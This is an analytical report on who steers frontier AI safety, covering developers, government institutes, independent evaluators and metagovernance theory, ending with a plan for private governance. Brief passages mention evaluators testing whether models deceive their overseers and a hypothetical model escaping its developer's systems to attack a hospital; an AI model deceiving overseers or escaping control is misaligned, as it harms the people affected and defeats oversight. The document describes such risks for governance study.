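# Who steers frontier AI safety when no authority sits above companies, institutes and evaluators

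## The companies, institutes and evaluators, and what each needs from the others

Frontier AI safety is the effort to keep the most capable AI models from doing severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into critical computer systems, or acting in ways their makers cannot control. A few companies build these models. Government institutes and independent, often nonprofit, evaluators test some of them. Hardly any of these organisations can give another a binding order, but they do influence one another. Political scientists call the steering of self-governing organisations metagovernance.

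### What the tests involve

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Officials define the category differently. In its first year, the British government's AI Security Institute picked systems likely to match or beat the state of the art, using the computing power spent on training as a rough guide, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In the United States, the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to identify "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's briefing *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

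A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a potentially dangerous area. The cheapest kind is a set of questions. A language model marks the answers against a rubric written by human experts, and the testers check its marking against human scores. For models that act as agents, testers supply software tools and set longer tasks, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Expert red-teamers try to get the model's help with, for example, the steps of a particular crime. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. Uplift studies come closest to answering the question people care about, but they are slow and hard to design.

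The AI Security Institute arranged these methods in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two on manual work, and the most serious cases get full red-teaming, which can last several weeks.

A low score is hard to interpret because a test only shows the abilities that the testers drew out of the model. Better prompts, extra training, added tools or weaker safeguards can all raise the score. Outsiders can write better prompts on their own, but they usually need the developer's help to retrain a closed model or switch off its safeguards. The institute admitted that it was far from being able to claim its tests showed the full extent of a model's abilities. It also judged the science too immature for an outside test to certify that a model is safe.

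Pre-deployment access means that a developer lets outsiders test a model before releasing it, while there is still time to fix what they find. Under a US executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. A month would be a tight fit for all three of the British tiers if testers ran them one after another. Even a longer window might open too late, because the British AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development itself.

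A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. A typical clause requires the company to add stronger safeguards before release and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft if evaluations show that the model could give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. Frameworks therefore depend on evaluations, because nobody knows that a model has crossed a threshold until somebody tests for it. A framework binds only the company that wrote it, which is also free to change it.

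### Who the actors are

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the strongest models. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI also develop large models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, which publish the weights of leading models so that anyone can download and run them. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Testers can examine an open model without anyone's permission, but they can't download it before everyone else can.

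Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members use it to compare safety practices and share information about threats. They also fund it, and it has no authority to overrule them.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of a government taskforce set up in April 2023, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and took its current name on 14 February 2025. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) at the end of November 2026. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.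 They nevertheless call it highly effective and credit its pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute does not publicly ask for more power, and in October 2026 it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

Its US counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Brussels think tank CFG, listed the institute's work as evaluations, fundamental safety research and standards. On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations"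 under the guise of national security. He directed the centre to be industry's main point of contact in government, sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its mandate also included assessing foreign systems for backdoors and guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

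The third name followed an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The preferred term is now "Super Intelligence", or SI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By 12 October the British institute was calling its partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page matches the June 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the substantive change came with the second name. By March 2026, a NIST slide deck (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, and security.

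The centre is small and unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. CFG recorded the same sum for 2024/25. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has also stopped publicly reporting how safely particular systems performed, which drew questions from Congress in August. The Associated Press report slightly overstates this change when it says the centre has stopped publishing its research, since NIST is collecting public comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for uplift studies.

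CFG counted the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, as the only member with regulatory powers in the international network of institutes. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for those enforcement powers. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. CFG saw a possible drawback in combining testing and enforcement, since a company may share less with a tester that can also punish it.

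Among the independent evaluators, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them. Commercial firms also do some of this work. Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark intended for government agencies in October 2026 through a partnership with the US centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

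### From Bletchley to the present

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic's framework drew on ideas from METR, then called ARC Evals, so the form that most large developers later adopted came partly from a nonprofit with no authority over any of them.

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause serious harm. Britain and the United States announced their institutes that week.

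The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the text that people still cite when they ask whether a company has kept its word. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu, now Z.ai. Each promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment, and take outside evaluations into account "as appropriate";
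- set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached them;
- assign responsibility and resources inside the company for all this;
- publish a framework before the next summit, and report publicly on how it was carrying out its promises, with exceptions for security and commercial secrets.

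In the strongest sentence, companies undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risk under their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the text names no body to check them. The signatories agreed only to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and the public take part in assessing risks, so a company could meet this commitment by saying that they take no part.

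In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU also agreed to work on shared risk thresholds. CFG expected governments to confirm the thresholds at the Paris summit in February 2025, but they did not. The summit focused much more on investment and adoption, and within four months the British and American institutes had dropped the word "safety" from their names. India hosted the next summit in February 2026.

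Most of the newer steps in the United States are bilateral or domestic. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US institute in August 2024. By June 2026 its successor had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated the older deals to suit the new administration, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The June order on voluntary review followed, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* linked the order to alarm about the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In September Trump asked the leading companies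 for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor the pact.

### Who depends on whom

In a hierarchy, one body can give the others binding orders. In a heterarchy, organisations depend on each other and none can command all the others. A governance network is a set of interdependent, self-governing organisations that try to solve a shared problem together. Frontier AI safety is mostly a heterarchy, with some hierarchy in the European Union.

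The companies hold the models, the computing power to run them and most of the technical knowledge. An institute without access can study only what the public can already use. The British institute came close to that position in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that it would not get to test the two companies' new models, and *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a report that Washington had lifted a block on British testing. The British government has more than research at stake because, according to *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), the institute keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they build more powerful agents.

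Companies also benefit from government testing. Few people are persuaded by a developer's own assurance that its model is safe, and a government tester with no stake in sales can make the claim more believable. Governments also have sensitive information about threat actors that companies lack, some of it classified, and testers often need it to work out how a model might contribute to an attack. Some companies told CFG that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work. OpenAI has asked US policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. A company might want that for the sake of safety, or because it prefers voluntary federal testing to regulation.

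Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research offer skill and independence, but find both hard to maintain without help from the organisations they examine. METR is funded by donations and has declined payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome finding may also have to ask the same company for access to its next model.

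Institutes and evaluators depend on the companies more than the companies depend on them. An institute or evaluator that falls out with the leading companies loses most of its purpose, while a company that falls out with an institute loses a capable tester and some credibility but can usually still release its model outside the EU.

| Who can refuse | Whom | What they can withhold | What makes refusal costly |
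| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | UK or US institute | Models before release, versions with weaker safeguards | Lost credibility, and the chance that legislators react |
| Developer | Independent evaluator | Access, internal information, computing credits | Lost credibility |
| Developer | European AI Office | A signature on the voluntary code | The AI Act applies anyway, with fines |
| UK or US institute | Developer | Testing staff, knowledge of threats, the standing of a public body | The institute needs access to the next model |
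| Independent evaluator | Developer | Its work and its name | It needs access and funding |
| Member company | Frontier Model Forum | Information, money, membership | The other members may stop sharing with it |
| US government | Its own centre | Money, a permanent director | Weaker federal knowledge of what models can do |

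## Metagovernance, the theory of steering organisations that govern themselves

Developers, institutes and evaluators can usually refuse one another, so anyone who wants to steer them has to shape the conditions under which they make decisions. *Metagovernance* (2016), a chapter in a handbook of governance theories, describes this "governance of governance" as deliberately managing and directing self-governing arrangements without undermining their ability to regulate themselves "too much". Most of the difficulty is in judging how much steering is too much.

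### Exchange, command and dialogue

The British sociologist Bob Jessop supplied much of the theory. His *Governance and Metagovernance* (2002) distinguishes three ways of coordinating people and organisations that depend on one another. In exchange, each party pursues its own interest and the market coordinates them. In command, a central authority sets goals and gives orders. In dialogue, independent parties keep talking, share resources and work out joint projects. His earlier paper *The Rise of Governance and the Risks of Failure* (1998) calls this kind of dialogue heterarchy. Frontier AI has all three: developers compete for customers, the European Commission can fine them, and the British AI Security Institute has to persuade them to share their models.

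In Jessop's theory, the parties to a dialogue don't have to be equals, and he thinks they almost never are. Evaluators need developers more than developers need them, which is consistent with his theory.

| | Exchange | Command | Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical example | Market | State | Network |
| What counts as success | Efficient use of resources | Reaching the chosen goals | Consent through negotiation |
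| Main way it fails | Inefficiency | Ineffectiveness | "Noise", a talking shop |
| Secondary way it fails | Market inadequacies | Bureaucracy, red tape | "??" |

The question marks in the last cell are Jessop's own. A market fails when it wastes resources, and a government fails when it misses its target. Failure is harder to define in a negotiation, because the partners may revise their goals as they go. Jessop suggests that dialogue fails when partners keep disagreeing about whether their objectives are still valid and can't agree on new ones. He also allows dialogue to be judged by whether it produced better long-term results than a market or a chain of command would have. This second test is more useful for frontier safety, because a group of companies could fully agree with each other while their models became more dangerous.

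Jessop gives four conditions for effective self-organisation:

- The parties need simplified models of the problem that still capture its important side effects. A capability threshold in a frontier safety framework is a simplification of this sort.
- They need to be able to learn together about what causes what, who is responsible, and who is able to act.
- They need methods for coordinating organisations with different interests and time horizons.
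- They need a shared view of the world, and a system of metagovernance that keeps expectations and rules of conduct stable.

Metagovernance works best when conditions are stable enough for people to learn from what they have tried. Jessop warns that in a turbulent environment, the lessons of past successes and failures may no longer apply. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, where a test that challenges one generation of models may be too easy for the next. A regulator writing rules for a fast-changing technology has the same problem, so it does not by itself favour command.

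Even a well-run network faces dilemmas. Its members have to cooperate while competing, and too much consensus can suppress useful conflict. A small, closed group can act quickly but may keep out people it needs. If everyone adopts the same best practice, the network is easier to steer but less able to adapt. Shared decisions blur responsibility, but clear lines of accountability can get in the way of joint work. Jessop thinks a network can manage these dilemmas but not solve them for good. It can, for example, give different bodies responsibility for different sides of a dilemma and change the balance between them over time.

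### Mixing the three modes, and failing at it

For Jessop, steering can mean redesigning a market, reorganising an organisation, or improving the conditions in which a network organises itself. He uses "metagovernance" in its fullest sense to mean adjusting the balance between exchange, command and dialogue. A government might, for instance, let developers negotiate common safety practices, keep a bill in reserve in case they stall, and buy AI systems only from companies that accept outside testing.

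Jessop calls metagovernance the "organization of self-organization" and warns against confusing it with a higher level of government. It does not require a new authority above the existing ones. The state becomes "first among equals". Public money and law still matter, but so do private money and expertise, and much of the state's influence comes from collecting and passing on information.

The state is an unusual equal, however. According to Jessop, it sets the ground rules, convenes the discussion, hears disputes, supports weaker parties and takes the political blame for failures. It also reserves the right to "open, close, juggle, and re-articulate" governance arrangements, sometimes for partisan advantage. The Trump administration used this right in June 2025, when it turned the US AI Safety Institute into a centre with a different name and mandate. Developers and evaluators had built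 working relationships with the old institute but had no authority over the decision.

Jessop expects metagovernance to fail too. If markets, states and networks are all prone to failure, so is any attempt to mix them, and nobody is in a position to guarantee the result. The steerers may misunderstand the problem, or what they want to govern may be ungovernable even with good knowledge. Politicians who promised to keep their distance may also step in when they see an advantage.

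Jessop advises people to plan for partial failure. They should decide what outcome they could accept if they only half succeed, and check regularly whether their actions are producing it. They should also keep several methods available, even if some duplicate each other, so that they can switch when one stops working. He calls this "requisite variety", after the cybernetic principle that a controller needs as many responses as there are kinds of disturbance. He adds "requisite irony", meaning that people should expect to fail but act as if they could succeed. A later chapter, *Governance Failure, Metagovernance and its Failure* (2021), repeats the warning that networks do not always solve coordination problems better than markets or states.

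A theory in which everything fails is hard to disprove, and it gives officials little help in judging which of two approaches will fail less badly. Jessop does accept that success comes in degrees, and his case for keeping alternatives available is useful in practice. A government that gave up its legal powers because voluntary testing was going well would have nothing to switch to if the testing stopped.

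### The four steering tools

Eva Sørensen and Jacob Torfing of Roskilde University in Denmark sort the means of metagovernance into four groups in *Metagoverning Collaborative Innovation in Governance Networks* (2017).

**Framing** means defining what a network is for and the conditions under which it works. A steerer can set overall objectives, promote a particular account of the problem, or reward the strategies it prefers with money and privileges. At Bletchley Park in 2023, for example, governments framed frontier AI as a possible source of serious harm that countries should address together.

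**Institutional design** creates a formal or informal place for particular organisations to meet and sets basic rules for how they deal with each other. Much depends on who is invited. Sørensen and Torfing warn that organisers tend to invite people they already know and feel comfortable with, and so miss people whose knowledge they need. The US executive order of June 2026 is an example of institutional design because it created a voluntary channel for developers to give the government early access to their models.

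**Facilitation** helps participants work together once they have joined, by making it easier for them to interact, mediating their conflicts and helping them learn from each other. The Frontier Model Forum facilitates when it gives rival developers a way to compare safety practices.

**Participation** means the steerer joins in the work, where it can bring the others' goals closer together and influence their criteria for decisions. The British institute participates when its staff test a model before release and look for vulnerabilities.

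Framing and institutional design are hands-off tools, which a steerer can use from a distance. Facilitation and participation are hands-on and require regular contact. Sørensen and Torfing argue that each pair needs the other. Without hands-on work, a steerer may set goals and rules that nobody adopts, and hands-on work rarely goes well without agreed goals and rules.

Their own example comes from care for the elderly. In 2010 a Copenhagen man hired a rickshaw and began taking nursing home residents for rides. When he and the home asked the city for money to buy one, a city official offered to pay for several if he would build a network of volunteer drivers. The official thus used funding to frame the task. The two then recruited a managing team, and the project gained local volunteer groups and an online booking system, all of which are forms of institutional design. They also led discussions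 about what care for the elderly should be, and took part in the work themselves. Within five years of the first purchase, the scheme had reached more than half of Denmark's municipalities and 18 cities abroad.

The case illustrates well how the tools fit together, but it is weaker evidence that they caused the scheme to spread, which may have happened simply because people liked the rickshaws. Sørensen and Torfing chose a successful project, relied on documents and interviews with its leaders, and had no similar project without such steering to compare it with.

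Members of a network lose their reason to take part if the steerer controls them too tightly, but with too little control they may pursue a strategy that conflicts with the public goals the steerer cares about. When government testing is voluntary, developers may release their models without it if the government demands too much. If the government demands too little, developers can decide which model it tests, for how long, and with which safeguards switched on.

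### What a steerer needs

A metagovernor also needs something to steer with. Sørensen and Torfing borrow a list from the political scientist Christopher Hood, who named four resources in the 1980s:

- Nodality is a central position with contacts throughout the field.
- Authority is formal power to decide, or informal standing that makes others listen.
- Treasure is money to pay for joint action.
- Organisation is the capacity to think about the network's work and support it.

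Sørensen and Torfing expect public bodies to have all four resources, nodality, authority, treasure and organisation (NATO), because they belong to a larger political and administrative system. They expect private actors to have one or more. In frontier AI the resources are more scattered. The European Commission has formal authority. The British institute has contacts, staff and money, but relies on informal standing. METR has less money than any large developer, yet the developers have listened to its ideas.

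Sørensen and Torfing's summary of the list has no obvious heading for control of the model itself, the most important resource in this field. A tester with plenty of contacts, respect, money and staff still can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

### Steering through somebody else

Governments often use third parties to influence a target. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In delegation, a principal gives an agent conditional authority and can take it back. In orchestration, an orchestrator enlists an intermediary that already shares its goals. The orchestrator can offer money, guidance or public approval, and can attach conditions to that support, but it cannot force the intermediary to cooperate.

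The US Commerce Department's relationship with its own centre is one of delegation, because the department can rewrite the centre's mandate. The centre's partnership with Scale AI on a chemistry benchmark is closer to orchestration, because Scale can leave and the centre cannot order it to write another benchmark.

Delegation and orchestration tend to fail in different ways. A principal can pick the most capable agent and rely on contracts to control it, so the typical problem is an agent that is able but unwilling to do the job. Many towns hired private firms to run their water supply and then found that the firms neglected maintenance. An orchestrator has to choose among willing organisations, which may not be capable enough. In post-war Kosovo, foreign donors worked with multi-ethnic groups that wanted reconciliation. Those groups had little influence because people on every side of the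 ethnic divide despised them for refusing to take sides.

Support can also make an intermediary too strong to steer. European governments helped their domestic banks grow into national champions in the 1990s. Once the banks depended less on their home markets, many lobbied to move oversight from the national to the European level.

Abbott and colleagues expect governments to orchestrate when they have little capacity of their own, when many other actors could veto a formal arrangement, or when the third party is useful because it is independent. A shortage of third parties can also leave governments able only to coax, even when they have formally delegated the work. For example, they rarely cancel contracts with defence companies that deliver late, because switching would be expensive and embarrassing. The same could happen with frontier evaluations if only a handful of organisations can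 do them.

Orchestration also works badly when the intermediary would have to take heavy losses. The mercenary captains of Renaissance Italy were reluctant to fight battles in which they might lose their soldiers and their living. An evaluator has a milder version of this problem if a government wants it to publish a finding that could make it lose access to the next model. Government money and endorsement may help, but they don't replace that access.

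### The shadow of hierarchy

Voluntary cooperation may depend on somebody having the power to make it compulsory. Jessop takes the phrase "in the shadow of hierarchy" from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf and applies it to negotiation between self-governing organisations. Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert later used the idea to study self-regulation by European industry, where hierarchy means the power to legislate.

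The threat of a law can give a company a financial reason to adopt a voluntary safety measure, even if it does not care about safety. Suppose the law would cost the company $100 million and the measure would cost it $10 million. If adopting the measure lowers the chance of the law by more than ten percentage points, the company saves money on average.

The shadow of hierarchy therefore works only if the company believes both the government's threat to legislate and its promise to hold off if the company behaves well. If the company is sure that no law is coming, or that one will come whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to act early. Even when the threat and the promise are credible, the company gains by doing whatever makes legislation less likely, which may look good to legislators but do little for safety. The result can be real precautions or well-timed announcements, depending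 on how closely the government can check what the company does.

Companies have other reasons to act voluntarily, such as protecting their reputation, avoiding accidents and keeping staff who care about safety. So a voluntary promise made while a bill is pending is consistent with the shadow of hierarchy, but does not prove that the threat of legislation prompted it.

### Who runs the network

Running a network day to day is a separate problem from steering it from outside. Provan and Kenis's *Modes of Network Governance* (2008) describes three ways to do it. Under shared governance, the members make decisions together. In the lead-organisation form, one member coordinates the rest. In the third form, a separate body called a network administrative organisation exists only to run the network. It can be a nonprofit even when all the members are commercial firms, as it was in two networks of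 wood-processing companies. The Frontier Model Forum resembles this third form.

Provan and Kenis predict which form will work best from four conditions:

| Form | Trust among members | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for joint skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared governance | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Sparse, centred on the leader | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
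| Administrative organisation | Moderate, members monitor it | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

Provan and Kenis think shared governance suits networks of fewer than six to eight organisations, because the number of relationships to manage grows quickly with each new member. By size alone, the six large developers that had joined the Frontier Model Forum by 2024 could have managed without a separate body. But they are also fierce competitors working on a highly technical problem, and by Provan and Kenis's reasoning both facts favour having one.

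These predictions are plausible but largely untested. In *Modes of network governance revisited* (2023), van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues reviewed 184 empirical studies that cite the original article. Although Kenis had helped to write that article, they concluded that all eight of its propositions were "still to be verified". About 85 per cent of the studies were case studies, and 77 per cent used data from a single point in time, which makes it hard to tell whether the form of governance caused the result. Only 47 explicitly examined whether the networks were effective.

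### How well the theory fits frontier AI

Most of this work comes from fields where government is at the centre. Health and social services were the largest group in the review by van den Oord and colleagues. A city that organises a care network usually pays for much of the care, employs some of the staff and can change the rules. In frontier AI, companies hold most of the resources and can often do without the network, at least for a while.

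Stevens and Verhoest (2016), in *How to Metagovern Collaborative Networks for the Promotion of Policy Innovations*, make a related criticism of earlier research on innovation networks, in which the metagovernor often had a strong and influential position. They chose to study one that didn't, Belgium's federal transport department. In 1997 politicians asked it to lead work on a national plan to move more than 15 per cent of road freight to rail and water by 2010. By then the country's three regions controlled road transport and inland shipping, the federal government kept little more than some responsibilities for rail, and neither level could overrule the other.

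The department first set the procedure alone. It planned to get the federal ministries to agree and then consult the regions in five meetings. The regions felt they had little say, and the first deadline, in January 2000, produced a short document with no concrete measures. The department then gave the regions a larger role and tried to settle rail first, since they cared most about it. The next deadline passed too. In 2002, hoping to speed things up, the department drafted a plan from points that seemed to have general support. The regions took this as paternalism, and by 2004 the participants had agreed on four principles limiting when the department could intervene. The regions soon turned to their own plans, and in 2010, after thirteen years, the department gave up.

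This department controlled the timetable and procedure too tightly, which annoyed the regions, but steered the substance too loosely. It left the participants to resolve their substantive disagreements themselves, and they failed to do so. According to a 2004 progress report, it should have given the discussions more direction. An AI safety institute could make the same mistake if it focused too much on the form of its testing agreements and never settled with developers what should happen after a bad result.

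One failed case can't show that weak steerers always fail. Stevens and Verhoest interviewed seven officials, five of them from the department. They acknowledge that studying only a failure may have led them to exaggerate the obstacles. The regions gained little from the federal department that they couldn't get on their own. A developer may gain more from an institute with skilled testers and classified knowledge of threats, and this gives the institute some influence even without authority.

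Defenders of the theory can also point out that it never required the state to be in charge. Sørensen and Torfing write that community leaders, interest groups and business leaders can be metagovernors if they are central enough and have the resources and ability. They add that public and private actors often do the job together, and that private actors can avoid some of the red tape. This account fits the spread of safety frameworks quite well. On this account, METR steered by framing when Anthropic drew on its ideas, and Anthropic steered by example when other developers followed, though the order of events doesn't show how much each mattered.

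Metagovernors may also compete, and Sørensen and Torfing warn that their efforts may then contradict each other. In the autumn of 2026, for example, Washington reportedly blocked British testing. Both governments were trying to shape the conditions under which developers submit to testing, and for a time Washington was undoing Britain's work. Competition can also help, because if one government loses interest in safety, a developer may still have to deal with another. Jessop recommends this kind of spare capacity.

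Metagovernance theory can describe how companies steer a network, but counting them as metagovernors means dropping the assumption that the steering serves the public. Sørensen and Torfing define a metagovernor partly by its aim of ensuring that a network produces public value, though they recognise that networks sometimes use a skewed idea of public value to hide private interests. A leading developer may promote a safety standard because it reduces risk, because smaller competitors can't afford it, or both.

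Frontier AI safety may also not be a network in the full sense. Provan and Kenis require a network to have at least three organisations working towards a common goal. The Forum and the international group of institutes qualify, but many of the important arrangements are agreements between one government body and one developer. Ideas about trust across a whole network are of little help in understanding these agreements. Orchestration and the shadow of hierarchy are more useful, because both concern what one organisation can get another to do.

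### When a steering tool counts as effective

The theory is better at classifying tools than at showing whether they work. A government can frame a problem, design a forum, facilitate a discussion and take part in it without changing anyone's behaviour. Abbott and colleagues note that orchestration can become whitewashing, in which people pretend to govern, or symbolic gestures by intermediaries that have lost interest.

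A useful test of a steering tool's effectiveness is whether an organisation did something it would not otherwise have done and a record ties that change to the tool. The record might be a developer's account of a safeguard it added after an outside tester found a weakness, a regulator's file, or matching statements from people on both sides.

The first part requires a judgement about what would have happened anyway, because developers fix many flaws for commercial reasons and also copy each other. Abbott and colleagues argue that critics should compare orchestration with having no governance at all, unless delegation is a realistic alternative. By that standard, a tool that brings a modest improvement is effective, even if it falls far short of what safety requires.

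If an organisation changed its behaviour but nothing on record shows why, the cause is unknown. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, for example, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023, so the promise can't explain why those frameworks exist. A company that published its first framework after signing may have done so because of the promise, but it may also have been following its competitors or reassuring its customers. Only a record of how it reached the decision could distinguish these motives.

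A tool is nominal if an organisation announced it but no change in behaviour can be traced to it. Which changes count depends on the tool's purpose. Publishing a framework fulfils a company's promise to publish one, but showing that the company would hold back a dangerous model takes evidence from an actual decision about a model.

A nominal tool may still have had effects that outsiders can't see. A developer can fix a flaw before release and tell only the tester who found it. The secrecy exceptions in the Seoul commitments and the American centre's silence about particular systems make such effects harder to trace. A company might also drop a plan because it expects a bad evaluation, which may leave no record. The test is therefore likely to miss more of the private, hands-on work of institutes and evaluators than of work done in public.

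Public records can also overstate the influence of outside testers. Developers look more trustworthy when they credit these testers with improving a model, and institutes need to justify their budgets. A developer's statement that a tester found a serious flaw its own staff had missed deserves more weight than general praise for a partnership, because the company has some reason not to disclose the miss.

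## Three views of who should steer

People who argue about frontier AI safety rarely talk about metagovernance, but much of their disagreement is about who should do it. Some want developers to govern themselves while private bodies check their work. Others want public institutes to steer through skill and persuasion. A third group thinks persuasion needs legal authority behind it. Some kind of outside checking has support in all three groups, but they disagree about who should pick the checkers, who should set the standards, and what should happen after a bad result.

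### Self-government with licensed checkers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, set out a detailed plan for governing developers through private bodies. Dean Ball was then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, and at Fathom, a group that promotes independent checks on AI. He doubts that anybody could control all AI development, and aims instead for "a modicum of order" among the few companies at the frontier. His plan works like this:

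1. A legislature authorises a public commission to license private bodies. Applicants have to show technical and legal competence, and independence from the industry.
2. Each private body publishes its own technical standards for safety and security.
3. A developer decides whether to join. If it does, the body certifies that it meets the standards and audits it once a year.
4. A certified developer gains protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
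5. The private body can take this protection away from a developer that breaks the standards.
6. The commission audits the private bodies and renews their licences periodically. It can revoke the licence of a negligent one, such as a body that ignores a developer's breaches.

In a federal version, the commission would include officials such as the head of NIST, alongside outsiders whom Congress and the president appoint. It could license and investigate but would have no broad power to write rules. Ball wants it to judge only whether an applicant is technically able to do the job, because he worries that a wider remit would invite political interference.

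The main benefit a company gains by joining is protection from some tort lawsuits, in which injured people sue whoever wrongly caused their injury. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital could still sue the criminal, but it could sue the developer only if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not apply if a model escaped from the company's own systems and attacked the hospital by itself. It also would not affect other laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights.

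Ball would accept weaker versions. The protection could stop above $500 million of property damage, for example. Or the law could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care and let the victim try to prove otherwise.

The offer appeals to developers only to the extent that they fear lawsuits. A developer that expects courts to blame the user has little reason to join. So even this plan for self-government relies on a legal threat, from courts instead of a regulator.

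Another danger is that developers will choose whichever private body is most lenient. Ball's answer is a form of collective punishment. Suppose companies A and B both sign up with a lenient body, and one of B's poorly supervised models causes a disaster. The commission can revoke the body's licence, which ends A's legal protection as well as B's. A therefore has a reason to avoid that body.

Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument and reserves it for serious misconduct, but it may be too blunt to use. So few companies build frontier models that one body could certify most of them, and revoking its licence would then expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. The commission might hesitate to do that, and developers would know it.

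### Speed, expertise and bad law

The case for private governance starts with the pace of the technology. Ball estimated in 2025 that algorithms were becoming about 400 per cent more efficient every year while computing also got cheaper. By his estimate, an expensive capability may cost a tenth as much a year later, so many more people could afford it.

Statutes have trouble keeping up with AI development. Lawmakers had tried to define frontier models by thresholds such as the amount of computing power used in training. Developers then found that extra training after the main run could greatly improve a model, which produced reasoning models. According to Ball, many of the thresholds would have missed these models even though they were plainly at the frontier. A private body could rewrite its standards without waiting for a legislature, but a public institute can also change its tests quickly.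 The slowness of legislation is therefore a better argument against detailed statutes than against government involvement.

Ball grants that the British and American institutes recruited able people, but he worries that legislators will underfund a public body and that it will be slow to adopt new technology, including the AI tools he thinks governance will need. He cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. It lacks funding and runs on outdated computer systems, even though its mission often has support from both parties. He argues that private governance bodies could raise money from philanthropists who already want to fund this work.

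The American centre's small budget fits his prediction, but the much larger British one shows that underfunding isn't inevitable.

Ball worries that either a central regulator or the courts would make bad law. He fears that a regulator would become the one place where every threatened profession goes to lobby. Lawyers or health workers, for example, could press for a rule that a licensed human must review any AI output that competes with their work. If the matter were left to the courts, the first real safety standards might come from a judge and jury with no knowledge of AI, in whichever case arrived first.

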